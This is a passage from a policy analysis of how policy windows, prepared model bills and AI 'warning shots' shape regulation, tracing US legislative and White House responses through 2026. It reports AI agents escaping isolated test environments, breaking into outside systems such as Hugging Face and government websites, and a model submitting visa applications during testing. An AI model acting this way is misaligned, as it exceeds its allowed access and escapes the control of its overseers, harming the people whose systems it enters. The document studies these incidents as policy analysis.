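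Balsa's missing bill therefore cannot explain why repeal failed. The best defence of Balsa's approach is that Lee's bill offers the losers nothing, whereas Balsa wants a deal that compensates them. Such a deal might have divided the opposition, but nobody had one ready when the waiver came. Balsa could also reply that the window for repeal has not opened yet, because a president's temporary waiver differs from a vote in Congress. That may well be true, but a strategy of waiting for the right window is very hard to judge if every crisis that brings no reform is dismissed afterwards as the wrong window.

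The waiver may still have helped the cause of repeal. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, cited in a Bloomberg article that Transport Topics republished, thinks the waiver has weakened the perception that the law is invulnerable. No commissioned study could have achieved this kind of softening up.

### A model bill for AI

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted a complete model bill in advance and published it in April 2024 as the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have created a federal office to license the most capable AI systems and sorted systems into tiers by how much concern they raised, with a quick exemption for narrow tools such as self-driving software. It also covered advanced chip tracking, liability for serious harm, whistleblower protections, and emergency powers to stop dangerous work.

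Writing legislation forced the Center to settle questions it could have left open in a white paper. Congressional staff kept asking which department would run the new office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, was an obvious candidate, but its employees made clear that they did not want to enforce anything. The Center concluded that the Commerce Department, the institute's parent, would need a new regulatory office. Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same solution in his own bill that December, though he may not have taken it from the Center.

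The Center promoted its bill in meetings with congressional offices and urged Congress to pass it immediately, though it did not think this likely. Its main plan was to make the bill familiar so that legislators could use it after a crisis. Congress never took up the bill, and the Center ran out of money and closed in 2025.

Its closure shows a practical weakness in the strategy. An entrepreneur has to pay salaries until a window opens, while donors see few results. The bill is still available, but the people who could explain it to a hurried staffer or revise it for newer systems have taken other jobs.

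*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) reports an experiment on how to get legislators interested in AI policy. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI policy think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators. They randomly varied whether legislators received a story about AI, expert information, or, in the control group, a plainer message about the think tank. They also varied whether the email presented AI as an ethical or an economic issue. They then measured engagement through actions such as clicking on links or signing up for a webinar.

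Stories and expert information increased engagement by about the same amount compared with the plain message. Whether a message focused on ethics or economics made little difference. Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the case studies that dominate the field, but clicking on a link takes much less commitment than sponsoring a bill. The result suggests that neutral documentation like Balsa's is no better at winning attention. It might matter more later, when a committee has to defend the details.

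### Objections and replies

A prepared text can go out of date, especially in AI, which changes faster than most subjects of legislation. Negotiators can update it, as they did in the EU when they fit general-purpose models into a text from 2021. Drafters can also let an agency adjust technical details, such as computing thresholds, so that the statute does not have to change with every generation of models. Neither updating the text nor delegating details helps if the basic approach is obsolete.

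Opponents also prepare, and in 2026 supporters of American shipping prepared better than its critics. On 22 July the House passed its annual defence bill, which included a rewritten version of the SHIPS for America Act, according to K&L Gates' *House Passes Historic NDAA Maritime Amendments* (2026). This part of the bill has roughly 100 sections and would raise the share of government cargo reserved for American ships from 50 to 100 per cent. Another amendment would extend preferences to some privately owned imports for the first time. The final bill was still unsettled at the end of October, and Schuler (2026), in *More Than 100 Lawmakers Push to Include SHIPS for America Act*, reported that 119 lawmakers were asking congressional leaders to keep the shipping provisions.

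Supporters of the Jones Act had research ready too. The American Maritime Partnership, an industry group, commissioned a study of the waiver's first 60 days, which found no evidence of military necessity and no meaningful relief in petrol prices. *Report Challenges National Security Case for Extended Jones Act Waiver* (Schuler, 2026) summarised the study in June. Prepared rivals make preparation more necessary, but also less valuable than the original argument implies. Being the only side with a prepared text is a great advantage, but it disappears when the other side has its own text and more votes.

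*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post, argues that additional effort now does more good through advocacy than through research. It notes that industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI in 2023 as civil society did. The Jones Act example supports this view, since Lee's bill had been available for years and lacked only allies. But much AI policy research has never produced text that anyone could adopt. For example, researchers suggested in 2020 that AI companies promise in advance to share extreme profits with the rest of humanity, and five years later the Center for AI Policy knew of no draft clause that a company could put in its charter. Advocates need both a text and a coalition, though the coalition is probably scarcer and certainly takes longer to replace.

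In *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026) describe what happens when a phenomenon is so new that hardly any information about it exists, a situation they call epistemic ambiguity. Kingdon, by contrast, assumed that policymakers have too much information and too many ways to read it. Under epistemic ambiguity, specialists cannot judge whether a proposal would work or what it would cost, so proposals cannot pass Kingdon's survival criteria, and the policy stream contains nothing that fits the problem. If a crisis forces governments to act anyway, they fall back on rules of thumb. One is the precautionary principle, under which a government restricts something until there is evidence that it is safe. The paper's examples include the European moratorium on genetically modified crops. Governments may also borrow a policy from another field, pass something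 symbolic, or put off the decision.

If this is right, a bill drafted today for an unknown kind of AI accident will fit the eventual problem only by luck. But the paper does not test its hypotheses, and AI is probably a mixed case, because nobody knows what the worst accident would look like but researchers and companies already know a fair amount about how models fail. Measures such as incident reports, outside testing and whistleblower protection would be useful after many different accidents, so drafters can prepare them without predicting the details. They can also work out in advance how to apply the rule of thumb. If a legislature is going to choose precaution in an emergency, it would do better with a tested procedure for pausing a dangerous system and ending the pause than with one its staff wrote that week.

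Hemesath and Wenzelburger also expect far-reaching proposals to become less viable as knowledge accumulates, because interest groups and parties settle into fixed positions around the evidence. If they are right, advocates of ambitious AI laws who wait until the risks are better understood will give their opponents time to organise.

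## Whether warning shots bring regulation

Many people who prepare AI laws in advance expect the demand for them to come from a "warning shot", an AI incident that harms or alarms people but stops short of catastrophe. They think AI systems will probably fail in small ways before they fail in a large one, and that an early failure will frighten politicians into passing rules they now reject.

The best support for this expectation comes from political scientist Thomas Birkland's research on focusing events. *After Disaster* (1997) uses congressional hearings and news coverage to compare what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that reveal the possibility of greater harm later, so a warning shot can qualify even if it does little damage.

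Oil spills are an encouraging example of a warning shot leading to regulation. Congress had argued for more than a decade about liability for spills, in large part over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and television viewers saw oil-covered birds for weeks. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990 and left the state laws in place.

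Nuclear accidents and hurricanes give less support to the idea that warning shots bring regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, opponents of nuclear power said the accident proved them right, while supporters pointed out that the containment building had held and nobody had died. After hurricanes, Congress mostly discussed relief, because few organised groups were pressing for prevention. Birkland's work therefore supports a narrower claim than advocates usually make. A disaster attracts attention, but policy change also depends on whether an organised group can use that attention and whether its opponents can dispute what the event meant.

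Sputnik changed American policy without hurting anyone. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower said it did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". But Senator Lyndon Johnson held hearings, the Soviets launched a larger satellite in November, and an American rocket exploded in front of television cameras in December. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act. Supporters of federal aid to education had failed for years to pass it until they presented it as a defence measure. Sputnik led the government to spend money and compete harder, which is easier to agree on than regulating an industry. A politician who thinks mainly about a rival country may respond to an AI scare by wanting to develop AI faster.

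### Why an alarming incident may change nothing

People need some understanding of a risk before they can see an incident as a warning about it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. A few researchers were alarmed, but many people found it funny, and Microsoft shortened the conversations. Because a warning shot does limited damage by definition, sceptics can always answer that nothing very bad happened. Critics of the warning-shot strategy conclude that campaigners must explain the risk to the public beforehand, just as they would have to if no accident were coming.

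Leicht adds in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that people may not recognize some harms as AI harms. A cyberattack that depended on AI may look like the work of very good human hackers, and investigators may discover AI's role only after politicians have moved on. He also thinks near-misses rarely make national news. If safeguards stop amateurs but not a determined group, the first visible attack could be very large, with no useful warning before it.

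Leicht also worries that an event less relevant to catastrophic risk will come first. A stock market panic over a fake video would bring in people who regulate social media, and a wave of layoffs would bring in unions and employers. Neither group has much reason to adopt the proposals of people who worry about catastrophe. By the time a more relevant incident happens, the parties will have taken their positions and passed their laws.

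The usual reply is that advocates can prepare for policy windows without hoping for disasters. Leicht himself recommends investing in ways to trace harms to AI quickly and building alliances with groups that would become important after a different kind of shock. This advice is sensible, but it drops the stronger claim that an accident alone would build support for regulation.

### Summer 2026: models break out of their tests

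Two of the main bills in Congress were older than the incidents. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill in September 2025 to have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. By 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

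In July an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took responsibility five days later and said it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Leicht's fear of late attribution did not come true here, but the conditions were unusually good because the developer was running the test itself and came forward, which a criminal gang using a freely available model would not do.

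The policy stream followed the problem stream within days. On 21 July Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill on testing models before release. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. They had published the draft seven weeks earlier, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The Framework (2026) places the AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, in the same week. That bill would require powerful models to have an emergency shutdown and would let the Department of Homeland Security order its use.

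The incident probably did not prompt most of this text. Warner published a package of bills on the day OpenAI took responsibility, so his staff must have started work on it earlier. The politics stream hardly changed, and none of the bills gained enough support for a floor vote.

### September: insiders raise the alarm

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by one of its models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

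Congress reacted more strongly to this than it had in July. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several new bipartisan efforts and the revival of old bills in the week after current and former employees went public. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do, and asked for a vote on their year-old bill. In the framework's terms, the employees acted as problem brokers and the two senators as policy entrepreneurs.

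This supports the view that people need someone to explain what an incident means. The break-ins had been public since July, but alarm grew sharply once people from inside the companies said what they thought the incidents meant. More incidents had also accumulated by then, so the employees' statements may explain only part of the increase.

The most important negotiations were in the Senate, where the majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. According to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to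 prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

Republican leaders outside these talks did not want a law. On 14 September President Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that the companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would cost America its lead over China. He had already signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that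 week. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a proposal to be ready for a vote.

Supporters of regulation were also divided over what to accept. On 16 September a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders, citing the summer's incidents. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and no federal override of stronger state laws. The override was one of the things Cruz most wanted. Before the Exxon Valdez, Congress had been stuck on the same question of whether federal oil spill law should override state law, but the AI break-ins had produced no comparable pictures and little damage that voters could see.

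### 29 September: a blocked bill and a voluntary accord

Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the AI safety talks had stalled and that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

That day Warner asked the Senate to pass a pared-down bill by unanimous consent. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted any federal standard to deal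 with the "patchwork" of state laws.

Republican senators had blocked another fast-track attempt earlier in the month. Its sponsor was John Kennedy, also a Republican (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*). These episodes do not show that a majority opposed either bill, because a single senator can block a request for unanimous consent. An ordinary vote would have needed 60 senators to get past a filibuster, and Thune, who was best placed to assemble them, had no agreed text.

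Meanwhile, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. When asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." According to the accord, it might "over time" make sense to turn the promised steps into law.

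The accord may have made a law less likely that autumn by letting politicians feel they had dealt with the problem. When Johnson spoke to reporters about AI that day, he praised the companies' principles and did not commit to any legislation. But Congress was not going to pass a bill then anyway, so the accord probably hurt supporters of regulation little in September. It also gave them a list of promises they could later use to judge the companies.

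### How the White House came to oversee AI companies

The White House changed its position in stages, beginning before the summer's incidents. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the first change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. Administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. News of Mythos's abilities changed their tone before any model had been caught breaking into a company.

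Trump himself took longer, announcing an "AI Force" five days after the "hoax" post while promising not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. On 4 October he set it up as the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a name that matches his 29 September order replacing the government's term "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that it has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities and decide what the federal government should be responsible for.

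The SI Force took its first action in response to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over the companies. AiSeek's news summary, *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), describes the requirement as mandatory but notes that the administration had not specified any penalties.

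This is the best evidence in 2026 for the warning-shot claim. An AI system did something alarming to the government itself, and the government responded with an instruction to the whole industry. The visa applications do not seem to have done lasting damage, so the incident was a near-miss, and its effect contradicts Leicht's view that near-misses have little political effect. But the administration did not need anyone's vote, so the incident only had to shift the politics stream inside the White House. The instruction is also as easy to revoke as Biden's order was.

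Trump was under other pressures when he signed the accord. Chief executives were asking for a slowdown, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had entered US government websites, and an election was five weeks away. Nobody outside the White House can say how much each influenced his decision.

### After the midterms

Three serious bills were before Congress by 4 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

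| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent verification organisations | A licence before each advanced model's release |
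| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a rule that would have applied directly to the summer's break-ins. The commerce secretary's power to order emergency halts would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force.

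The administration kept to its voluntary approach but added deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies would each hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and publish a timeline for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards and aim to have held a board committee review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors' work itself has no deadline.

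The dates help to separate the effects of the incidents from those of the election. The accord, the SI Force and its reporting instruction, the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills, and the Senate talks all came before the election on 3 November. The result cannot have caused them, though fear of it may have. The election matters more in explaining what followed. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their outline on 19 November, when it was clear that Democrats would take control of Congress in January.

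The change on state laws is harder to explain. In June, Trahan had accepted a three-year override of state laws in a bill with Obernolte, a Republican. Her revised bill has no override, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though she has said they are still talking. Her party is about to take control, so it has less reason to make that concession. But advocacy groups had already cited the incidents in September when they demanded the override's removal, so the election probably strengthened an objection that the incidents had made more popular.

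None of the three bills had come to a vote by 4 December. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, had said in September that Congress should take up AI in the weeks after the election unless a catastrophe forced it to act sooner. Even in January, Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and a bill will then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
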